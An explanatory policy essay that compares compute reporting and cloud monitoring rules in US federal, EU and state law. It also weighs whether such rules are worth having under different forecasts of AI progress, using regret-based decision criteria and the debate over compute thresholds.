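# Compute reporting and monitoring: does their value depend on how AI develops?

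## What compute reporting and cloud monitoring require

Compute reporting rules legally require AI developers, or the owners of large data centres, to tell a public authority about very large training runs or very large stocks of chips. Related cloud monitoring rules require companies that rent out computing power, or "compute", to check who their customers are and keep records of large workloads. Both are part of a wider group of rules that use compute to identify the AI models and companies that deserve attention. Lawmakers chose compute largely because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an outsider can check it afterwards.

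The United States introduced the first rule of this kind in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required companies to report on models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then the European Union had written a lower threshold into its AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws for the developers of the most powerful models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these state laws.

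Supporters often say that compute reporting and cloud monitoring make sense however AI develops. That claim is hard to judge in general because the measures differ a good deal in what they require companies to disclose, and several of the best-known ones are either no longer law or not yet law.

### Counting computation

Current AI models consist mostly of parameters, which are numbers that a training process adjusts little by little until the model predicts its training data well. This takes a vast amount of arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of the kind computers do on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce it. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) instead. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, compares training compute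 to the distance a car has travelled.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. The thresholds in current law are powers of ten, such as 10^25 and 10^26 operations, the second being ten times the first. The American texts count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't stay under the threshold just by using integer operations instead.

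For language models, two numbers give a good estimate of the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two come from a first pass, in which the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum. The US Commerce Department counted operations the same way when it proposed a reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). A second pass, in the opposite direction, calculates how each parameter should change and takes about four operations. The estimate ignores some smaller computations, and for models that use only some of their parameters on any one token, N is the number used.

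For a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10^13), six times their product is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and just over a third of California's threshold of 10^26, so the model falls under the EU's stricter duties but outside the Californian law. With the same number of parameters, a model would reach California's threshold at about 42 trillion tokens and the EU's at about 4 trillion.

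The formula describes one long training run, but developers usually do more than that. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, there is no agreed standard for what a compute estimate should include. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the phase in which a model learns from a large, general body of data. The EU counts everything a developer does to improve the model before release, including generating synthetic training data. California adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training rewards success.

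The difference can decide whether a law applies. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The customary estimate puts the model below California's threshold of 10^26, but the state's own method puts it at 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers the developer.

Inference compute is the computation used to run a model after training. Each token then needs only a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter. The example model would use 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token and 8 × 10^14 for a thousand-token answer. About 45 billion such answers would use as much compute as its entire training, and a hundred million users asking one question a day would reach that total in about fifteen months. No threshold discussed here counts inference compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed the European and earlier American federal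 thresholds and Britain's voluntary code and found that none attached a duty to inference. California's definition likewise covers only training and later modification.

### Trigger, information and control

Governments can put compute data to three uses, and people who argue about these rules often have different ones in mind.

When compute is used as a trigger, a developer that determines its model has crossed a compute threshold takes on duties, such as testing the model or publishing a safety plan. Officials may never see the compute figure. When reporting is used for information, officials learn who is training what, where and on what scale, whether or not any further duty follows. Control means restricting what people do with computing, for example by barring a customer from renting certain chips. A single instrument can combine these uses, and it can fail at one while still serving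 another. If a threshold no longer picks out the most capable models, it makes a poor trigger, but a register of the country's largest clusters would still show who is able to train on a large scale.

| Instrument | What it counts | Who must report what, and to whom | Use of compute data | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Models above 10^26 operations (10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences); clusters with a peak of 10^20 operations per second | Developers: training plans, security, test results. Cluster owners: location and total computing power. Both to the Commerce Department | Trigger, information | Revoked in January 2025 |
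| Commerce reporting rule (proposed September 2024) | Training runs above 10^26 operations; clusters above 10^20 operations per second | Developers and cluster owners: quarterly notices and answers to questions, to Commerce | Trigger, information | Proposal only |
| Commerce cloud-customer rule (proposed January 2024) | Foreign customers; their training runs, at first above 10^26 operations | Cloud companies: the customer's identity, the existence of the run and its estimated number of operations, to Commerce | Trigger, information, control | Proposal only |
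| Commerce remote-access rule (November 2026) | Remote access to advanced chips, not training compute | Mainly a restriction on access | Control | Issued as an interim final rule |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | Developers: notice with supporting evidence, to the European Commission | Trigger, information | In force |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; developer revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Developers: published reports, and incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. Large developers also: a published safety framework, and risk summaries to the same office | Trigger | In force |
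| New York RAISE Act | The same criteria as SB 53 | Large developers: a published safety framework, and incidents to the state | Trigger | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, in a structure close to SB 53 | Safety framework, incident reports, outside audits | Trigger | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

### The federal reporting rules

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required reports on both AI models and computing clusters. A company developing a model above the order's compute threshold had to report its training plans and the protections around them, who held the model's weights (its parameters), and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of it. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing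 power. The order defined a large cluster as machines in one data centre, connected by fast links, with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at its peak of 10^20 operations per second, would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in about twelve days. At 40 per cent of peak, which is closer to what developers achieve, it would take about a month. The cluster rule thus covered anyone who could cross the model threshold within weeks, whether or not they meant to.

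The Commerce Department used the order at least once. On 26 January 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. In September of that year the bureau proposed making the reporting permanent. Each quarter, companies would report any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large computing cluster, that they planned within the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. For clusters, the proposal dropped the order's condition that the machines be in a single data centre and raised the required link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

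The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and noted that the threshold for models was above all or virtually all models then in use. It justified the rule almost entirely as a source of information. It argued that officials needed to know how many companies were developing these models or owned the hardware to do so, and how safe and secure the models were. The rule's authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president survey American industry for national defence. The bureau would have kept the answers confidential.

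Neither the order nor the proposal expressly required developers to report how many FLOP they used to train a model. The order expressly asked for an amount of computing power only for clusters. A notice that a run exceeds 10^26 FLOP gives officials a lower bound, and the bureau could have asked for the exact figure in its follow-up questions, since the proposal left the list of topics open. No final rule appears to have followed, and the order that the proposal was meant to implement has been revoked.

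The federal government's replacement does not depend on compute reports. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, describes the order as a voluntary arrangement in which companies may give the government access to their models before release. Officials may learn more about a model's abilities from this access than from any FLOP count, but only if the company takes part.

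### Cloud companies and their customers

Many developers rent computing instead of owning it, so a cloud company may know of a training run before any government does. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American sellers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented servers on which customers run their own software) verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers do the same. The sellers would also tell the Commerce Department when a transaction could allow a foreign customer to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity.

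The executive order required the report to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. The proposed rule added an estimate of the number of operations in the run. Until the department set its own criteria, the order's test covered models that both needed more than 10^26 operations and trained on a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre.

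Under the proposal, the Secretary of Commerce could also forbid or restrict accounts for foreign persons who use American cloud services in cyberattacks, or for customers from countries where many people do so. This power depends on conduct, not on the amount of compute used, so the Secretary could use it even against someone who rents only a few servers.

The proposal's identity checks are based on a January 2021 executive order, which was not affected when the 2023 order was revoked, but its reports on training runs are based on the 2023 order. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, listed the whole proposal as not yet enacted in March 2025, and no final version appears to have been issued since. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to check their customers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it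 in September 2024. According to CSIS, later laws in California, New York and Illinois put no duties on these operators.

US rules to control access to cloud computing have advanced further than rules to collect information about its use. As late as January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security did not regard the sale of cloud computing as an export, so a company barred from buying advanced American chips could still rent them. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes a bill to change this, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22. In November, the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim final rule against using data centres in third countries to get round existing chip restrictions. The House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in *Commerce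 Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a block on Chinese AI firms and other restricted entities.

The bureau's announcement covers who can access which chips and mentions no threshold for training runs. But a cloud company can hardly obey such a restriction without knowing who its customers are, so the restriction may lead to some of the identity checks that the 2024 proposal never made compulsory.

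In January 2025, the federal government also issued an export rule that set an adjustable compute threshold above which models themselves came under export control. The rule, described in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), is now defunct.

### Europe and the states

Of the instruments in the table, the EU AI Act is the only one in force that gives officials compute figures. Under the Act, a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will, and to include the information that shows this. Annex XI adds the computational resources used in training to the technical documentation that authorities can request.

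According to CSIS, developers of models above the compute threshold must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European AI Office can impose the same duties for a model below the threshold. Basic duties on documentation and copyright begin at 10^23 FLOP, a figure set in the Commission's guidelines, not in the Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and fine developers (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*).

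A reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers many more models than one of 10^26. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI had identified three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Epoch relies on estimates, and American law does not require developers to publish their compute totals, so the true numbers could well be higher.

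California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts training one with the intention of using that many, is a "frontier developer", whatever their revenue. A revenue test applies only to the second tier, though summaries of the law, including CSIS's, sometimes treat it as a condition for any coverage. A frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its release date, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

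The heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. None of these documents has to contain a compute figure, and developers don't have to register with the state when they cross 10^26. Each company works out for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, and the law gives officials no compute data of their own to check whether a company has miscalculated or kept quiet.

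New York and Illinois have followed the same pattern. CSIS notes that the final version of New York's RAISE Act adopted California's criteria. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for large developers, who will have to disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours once the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Registration will at least give the state a list of these developers. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time, and its main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor might well look at training records, but the duties CSIS lists for the two states do not include reporting a compute figure.

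California's legislators expected the compute threshold in SB 53, 10^26 operations, to become outdated. The bill's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether others can verify the answer. The department can only recommend changes, so the threshold will remain in place until the legislature votes to change it.

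## When a policy counts as robust and when it depends on the forecast

A threshold that will probably go out of date, like California's, can still be worth enacting. The rule may do enough good while it works to justify later problems, or it may cause so few problems that its timing hardly matters. Supporters of compute rules make both arguments, often using the same few terms ("robust", "no-regret", "low-regret"), although a policy can meet one of these standards and fail another.

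### Four standards

Each standard needs a list of policies, a list of scenarios (ways AI might develop) and a score for how well each policy does in each scenario. None of the standards needs probabilities for the scenarios, which makes them attractive when experts can't agree on what is likely.

A policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. A government then has no reason to choose the dominated policy, whatever it believes about the future. Dominance rarely settles an argument, because most serious proposals do better than their rivals in some scenarios and worse in others.

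A no-regret policy does at least as well as doing nothing in every scenario considered. A policy can pass this test even if another option would do far more good. It can also pass because nobody thought of a scenario in which it does harm.

"Low-regret" is looser and has no settled definition. People generally use it for a policy that may lose something in some scenarios, provided the loss is small. Nobody can check the claim unless they say how small the loss must be.

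Minimax regret gives the word "regret" a stricter meaning:

regret of a policy in a scenario = best score any available policy gets there − this policy's score there

The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest. Regret here is measured against the choice that would have been best in hindsight, so a no-regret policy, which is defined by a different comparison, can still have a large regret.

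"Robust" covers several of these ideas. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask for policies that "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if their key assumptions turn out to be wrong, a standard close to no-regret. Other writers call a policy robust if it does reasonably well in most futures, even if it does some harm in a few. The opposite is a scenario-dependent policy, which is worth having in some scenarios and useless or harmful in others.

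### An example with invented numbers

Suppose there are only two scenarios. In one, compute tracks capability, so the models with the most training compute are also the most capable. In the other, called decoupling, that link weakens. The government can do nothing, require only reports, or attach duties such as safety testing to a compute threshold (a compute trigger). Each option gets a made-up score in each scenario. The compute trigger's score is negative under decoupling because it burdens developers of fairly harmless models and misses some dangerous ones.

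| Policy | Score if compute tracks capability | Score under decoupling | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Duties triggered by compute | 10 | −3 | 4 |
| Reporting alone | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Reporting beats doing nothing in both columns, so it is a no-regret policy. The compute trigger is not, because it does worse than nothing under decoupling. But the trigger is still the choice under minimax regret, because reporting scores 6 points less than the trigger if compute tracks capability, while the trigger scores only 4 points below the best available score of 1 if decoupling happens.

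If the misdirected rule is more harmful, so that the trigger scores −8 under decoupling instead of −3, the trigger's largest regret rises to 9. Reporting's stays at 6, so minimax regret picks reporting. The two policies tie when the trigger scores −5 under decoupling. With reporting and everyone's forecasts unchanged, the choice depends on how much damage a compute trigger does when it applies to the wrong models, which the usual arguments about the future of AI don't address.

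An official who is willing to use probabilities can compare expected values instead. With the original scores, the trigger has the higher expected value if the chance that compute tracks capability is above 40 per cent. With −8 in place of −3, the chance has to be above 60 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor object that there is neither a class of similar past events nor a precise model from which to calculate AI risk, so forecasters' figures are personal judgments and often differ by orders of magnitude. The same difficulty applies to forecasting whether compute will stop tracking capability, so if they are right, an official may have no good way of telling a 40 per cent chance from a 60 per cent one.

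Minimax regret also has a weakness, because adding a policy to the list can change which of the others it favors. Suppose we add a policy of testing every developer's models, however little compute they used. It scores −5 if compute tracks capability, since a threshold would have found the right models at much lower cost, and 7 under decoupling. The trigger, which scores its original −3 under decoupling, is now 10 points below the best score there, while reporting's largest regret is still 6. Minimax regret therefore switches from the trigger to reporting, even though the new policy has a largest regret of 15 and nobody would choose it. The no-regret test doesn't have this problem, because it only compares a policy with doing nothing.

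### Searching for the conditions of failure

Two scenarios are enough to explain the criteria but far too few to test a law. Robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, uses many more possible futures. According to Lempert and Popper, two of its founders, the method grew out of work in the early 1990s on problems such as climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) describes the method as meant for "deep uncertainty", in which the people involved don't know, or don't agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related.

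*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) sets out a cycle of four steps. Analysts and officials first agree on their goals, the policies they might adopt and what they are uncertain about. They then use a computer model to work out how each policy performs under many combinations of assumptions; Lempert describes thousands to millions of runs. Next, the analysts search the results for what the failures have in common. Finally, they compare the trade-offs between policies, look for ways to repair the weak ones and, if necessary, repeat the cycle.

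In the example above, the scenarios came before the scores. Robust decision making instead finds the important scenarios by searching for the circumstances in which a particular policy fails. Lempert gives the case of Sacramento's 2016 regional transport plan, which had to improve mobility and equity while meeting strict greenhouse gas targets. Analysts used search algorithms to find the plan's vulnerabilities.

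For example, if the original scores in the table apply per year, each rule stays in force for ten years, and decoupling begins after t years, then the compute trigger scores a total of 10t − 3(10 − t), or 13t − 30. That is worse than having no rule if decoupling begins within about 2.3 years. Reporting scores 4t + (10 − t), or 3t + 10, so the trigger beats it only if decoupling begins after more than four years.

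But suppose the legislature repeals the trigger within a year of decoupling. The rule can then lose a total of no more than 3 points, and it does worse than nothing only if decoupling comes in roughly the first four months. In this example, being able to change the rule quickly protects the public better than a slightly more accurate forecast would. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) likewise favours near-term strategies that can adapt as events unfold. California has an annual review, but the review can't itself change the law.

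A full analysis would vary many more factors at once, such as the pace of algorithmic progress, the cost of compliance and the time a legislature takes to act. No one appears to have published one for compute rules. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) recommends robust decision making for AI governance, arguing that policies built on a single forecast lead either to deadlock over the assumptions or to overconfidence. The paper itself proposes a registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their plans for responding to a crisis.

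The method may be of limited use here. Planners in Sacramento could draw on long experience of how people travel, but nobody has a comparable model of how a reporting rule changes what AI developers do, or what harm it prevents. Running a poor model a million times doesn't improve it. The method's defenders reply that they don't use models to predict. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, gives the aim as better decisions, not better predictions. That reply is partly right, because such an exercise could show which assumptions a compute rule depends on, though probably not how much good the rule would do.

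### Who has called compute rules robust

Few people have said outright that compute reporting or cloud monitoring is worth having however AI develops. Many more have said this about transparency in general, or have defended compute thresholds with conditions.

Among policy organisations, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, comes closest to an outright claim of robustness. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues require each measure to "impose low costs, or deliver clear benefits" even if AI never comes to automate AI research. They recommend a federal registry of AI chips, compiled from what chipmakers know about their customers, and want American intelligence agencies to track where foreign competitors keep large amounts of compute and how they use it. They want AI companies to publish voluntarily how they divide their own compute between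 training, experiments and serving customers, but recommend against a legal mandate, so the "low-regret" label doesn't cover a duty to report training runs.

Fist and colleagues are unsure whether AI will automate its own development, and they label a proposal "robust" based on how it fares under that uncertainty. A chip registry could pass this test easily and still lose much of its value if AI capability came to depend less on large stocks of chips.

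The same is true of *AI Preparedness*, a report from the Brussels think tank CFG. It selects twenty "robust" policy options from more than forty by judging them against five scenarios: a plateau in AI progress, domination by a few firms, an arms race, international diplomacy, and a takeoff in which AI improves itself. One of the twenty is technology for verifying international agreements, including hardware that tracks where developers train their models. CFG rates it essential in the arms race and diplomacy scenarios, moderately valuable if a few firms dominate, and less pressing if progress plateaus. None of the five scenarios isolates decoupling.

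CFG's "robust" is also a weaker standard than "no-regret". Seven staff members scored the options, and if three or more saw serious downsides in a particular scenario, CFG flagged the option as potentially controversial but did not necessarily drop it. CFG says the method relies on expert judgment, not quantitative modelling. It also rates promoting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as robust across its scenarios, but it doesn't expect the 10^25 FLOP threshold to last and advises the EU to consider raising it as training methods change.

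Narayanan and Kapoor apply the term "no regret" to transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI, reports of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers, but they do not list compute reports. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they are sceptical of monitoring data centres to restrict who can build powerful AI, which they expect to become less and less practical as training gets cheaper. Their objection is to using compute data for control, and it leaves open whether officials should collect the data for information.

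Narayanan and Kapoor later published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), with three authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon transforms the world. All of them support transparency, auditing and reporting, and think that transparency about AI development helps under a variety of worldviews. This is good evidence that disclosure appeals to people with very different forecasts. However, they want companies to release information about capabilities, safety techniques, incidents and test results, and don't mention compute.

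Mina Narayanan, Jessica Ji and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, which compares the assumptions behind five American proposals from industry, civil society, academia and government. All five relied on disclosures by AI companies. The two from government, California's SB 1047 and a framework by four US senators, also assumed that compute thresholds, customer screening and reports from compute providers are useful. The other three proposals didn't state these assumptions. The people who wrote them may still have agreed, but their support for company disclosure can't be counted as support for compute reporting.

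Writers who deal with compute thresholds directly tend to claim less for them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using them to identify models that deserve a closer look, and says regulators should update them and add other measures as the technology changes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes much the same position. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* calls compute an increasingly unreliable guide to capability, but argues that policies based on it still have advantages that many alternatives lack. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) is more pessimistic, and warns of serious consequences for rules that assume developers will keep scaling up pre-training. According to all four, the value of a threshold depends to some degree on how AI develops.

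### Useful in every scenario, worth its cost in every scenario

However AI develops, compute reports should rarely make officials' decisions worse, because officials can ignore reports that contain nothing useful. But the same is true of almost any information, so if that were enough to count as useful in every scenario, a government could justify asking for nearly anything.

It is harder to tell whether reporting is worth its cost, because the cost applies in every scenario while the benefit varies. Suppose the scores of 4 and 1 for reporting left out costs of 2 points in either scenario. The net scores are then 2 and −1. The reports are as useful as before, but reporting is no longer a no-regret policy, because under decoupling the government would do better without it.

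Reporting takes staff time at companies and agencies, creates a risk that commercial secrets leak, and may give false confidence to officials who take the reports for a full picture. These drawbacks may well be small for a rule as narrow as the Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal. Mina Narayanan and colleagues likewise consider reports from buyers and sellers of compute easier to introduce than a licensing system. Even a modest benefit under decoupling could outweigh drawbacks that small.

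Cloud monitoring needs a stronger justification because the department's proposed identity checks would have covered foreign customers whatever they were running, and most of those customers have no connection to advanced AI. Decoupling would make the accompanying reports on large training runs less informative without making the checks any cheaper. The case for the checks would then have to depend more on their other uses, such as catching hackers and enforcing restrictions on who may use advanced chips.

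## The view of AI progress that compute rules assume

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 19 researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, makes the fullest case for governing AI through compute. It starts from the three technical inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute comes from machines that somebody has to build, house and power, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that four properties make it easier to govern than data or algorithms.

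Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, and a chip working for one customer can't do another's work at the same time. It is quantifiable, since officials can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated. When the paper appeared, the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which chipmakers use to print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactured most of the leading AI chips, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors.

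According to Sastry and colleagues, these properties help governments see who is developing AI, steer computing power towards some projects and away from others, and enforce rules by cutting off access. These are the information and control uses of compute data. The trigger use depends less on the four properties than on a close connection between compute and danger. Sastry and colleagues also argue that, other things being equal, compute is among the most reliable indicators of an AI system's potential impact.

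Critics mostly accept that compute is easier to measure than the alternatives. Their complaint is that a government that regulates by compute also accepts a particular account of how AI progresses. That account has five premises:

1. A model's capability follows its training compute.
2. The gravest risks appear first in the models with the most training compute.
3. Only a few actors can train models at that scale.
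4. Outsiders can see large training runs.
5. Training is the right moment to act.

Few rules depend on all five assumptions. Safety duties that begin at a compute threshold work only if compute tracks capability and danger, but they don't require visible data centres as long as developers calculate their training compute honestly. A register of large clusters can work even if compute doesn't track danger, but it would miss a developer that trained on many small, scattered clusters. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, identifies three assumptions behind the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and considers all of them problematic: that developers can measure or report training compute reliably, that the threshold separates higher-risk models from lower-risk ones, and that it will stay useful.

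### Capability and training compute

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes international AI institutions modelled on those for nuclear energy. Belfield, also a lead author of the Sastry paper, bases the proposals on the "key assumption" that AI progress will continue to come largely from increases in compute. Belfield writes that the proposals would be "much less motivating" if scaling stopped working, or if algorithms or distributed training improved significantly.

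The main support for the link is a set of regularities called scaling laws. Researchers measure a language model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts text, and find that it falls smoothly as compute rises:

loss ≈ a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If b is 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. Developers have acted on this relationship. Sastry and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, and grew by a factor of about 350 million over 13 years. Companies would be very unlikely to have spent so much if the results had disappointed them.

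But loss is an average over a large amount of text, while governments worry about specific abilities such as finding security flaws. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that scaling laws don't reliably predict a model's performance on an individual task, which can improve suddenly. So even if a scaling law predicted loss reliably, officials would still be unsure which abilities a model gains when it crosses 10^26 FLOP.

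The link between compute and capability also weakens if better algorithms get more from the same compute, or if developers distil a strong model into a cheaper one. It weakens too if inference compute makes a model below the threshold as capable as those above it, which *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a threat to the whole approach. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that thresholds speed up this weakening by giving developers another reason to save compute. Sastry and colleagues concede that this could happen but point out that developers already have strong reasons to save compute. They are probably right about rules that only require reports, because a report costs very little compared with a large training run.

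### Hooker's critique and later events

The best-known challenge to compute thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). Sara Hooker led the research lab at Cohere, a company that builds language models, at the time. She calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and argues that governments overestimate how well anyone can predict what models will be able to do at a given scale.

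Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises the evidence for policymakers. Developers can improve a model without additional compute by removing duplicate or poor data, or by further work after pre-training, such as fine-tuning the model to follow instructions or teaching it to use software tools. Progress also comes from algorithmic inventions such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Cohere also points to a public leaderboard on which models with fewer than 13 billion parameters often matched or beat larger ones. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion, and Cohere's own Aya 23, with 8 billion, outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion.

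These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. A small model can therefore use more training compute than a large one. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as a 180-billion-parameter model trained on 667 billion tokens. The larger models in Cohere's pairs were also older. The leaderboard mainly shows that developers learned to do more with a given number of parameters over time. It doesn't show that, among the best models of a given month, those with less compute were as good as those with more.

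Cohere also wrote that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds then in place. That was probably true of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which was already twice the European threshold.

Later events have supported Hooker's main claim, that the relationship is unstable. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, now match the scores of leading closed models within months of the closed models' release. The argument from small models has held up less well for the most capable models, which come from companies that can pay for enormous training runs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind.

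It is harder to say whether the leading models also used the most training compute. Of the three models that Epoch AI had placed above 10^26 FLOP by May 2026, two came from xAI, which is not one of the three companies that Mantell and Stewart name at or near the top. Compute could have become a poor guide to which models lead, or it could equally be that the leaders' newer models used more compute but nobody outside those companies has been able to estimate how much.

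Researchers haven't settled the wider argument over compute thresholds either. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a "clear lack of consensus." It places Hooker among those who would avoid the thresholds because they measure risk poorly. Others support them if governments design them well, and a third group would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. The paper suggests thresholds that combine compute with test results, and notes that the easiest measures to collect may be the least informative about danger.

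### Where the gravest risks appear first

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published when GPT-4 was still current, argues for concentrating on the largest models. It accepts that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, but points out that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably show up in them first.

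The European Commission, as Cohere quotes it, reasoned more cautiously that nobody yet understood the capabilities of models above the threshold well enough, and that these models could pose systemic risks. On this view, the largest models deserve attention because they are unfamiliar, even if most turn out to be harmless.

Evidence from cybersecurity fits the idea that new risks appear first in the leading models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, so officials watching only the leading companies would have had some warning.

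The model that arrives later may still do more harm if people can download it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this for a downloaded copy. Users can also remove a downloaded model's safety training. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed it from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. A threshold that identifies the leading model therefore gives a few months' notice of abilities that will soon be much harder to supervise.

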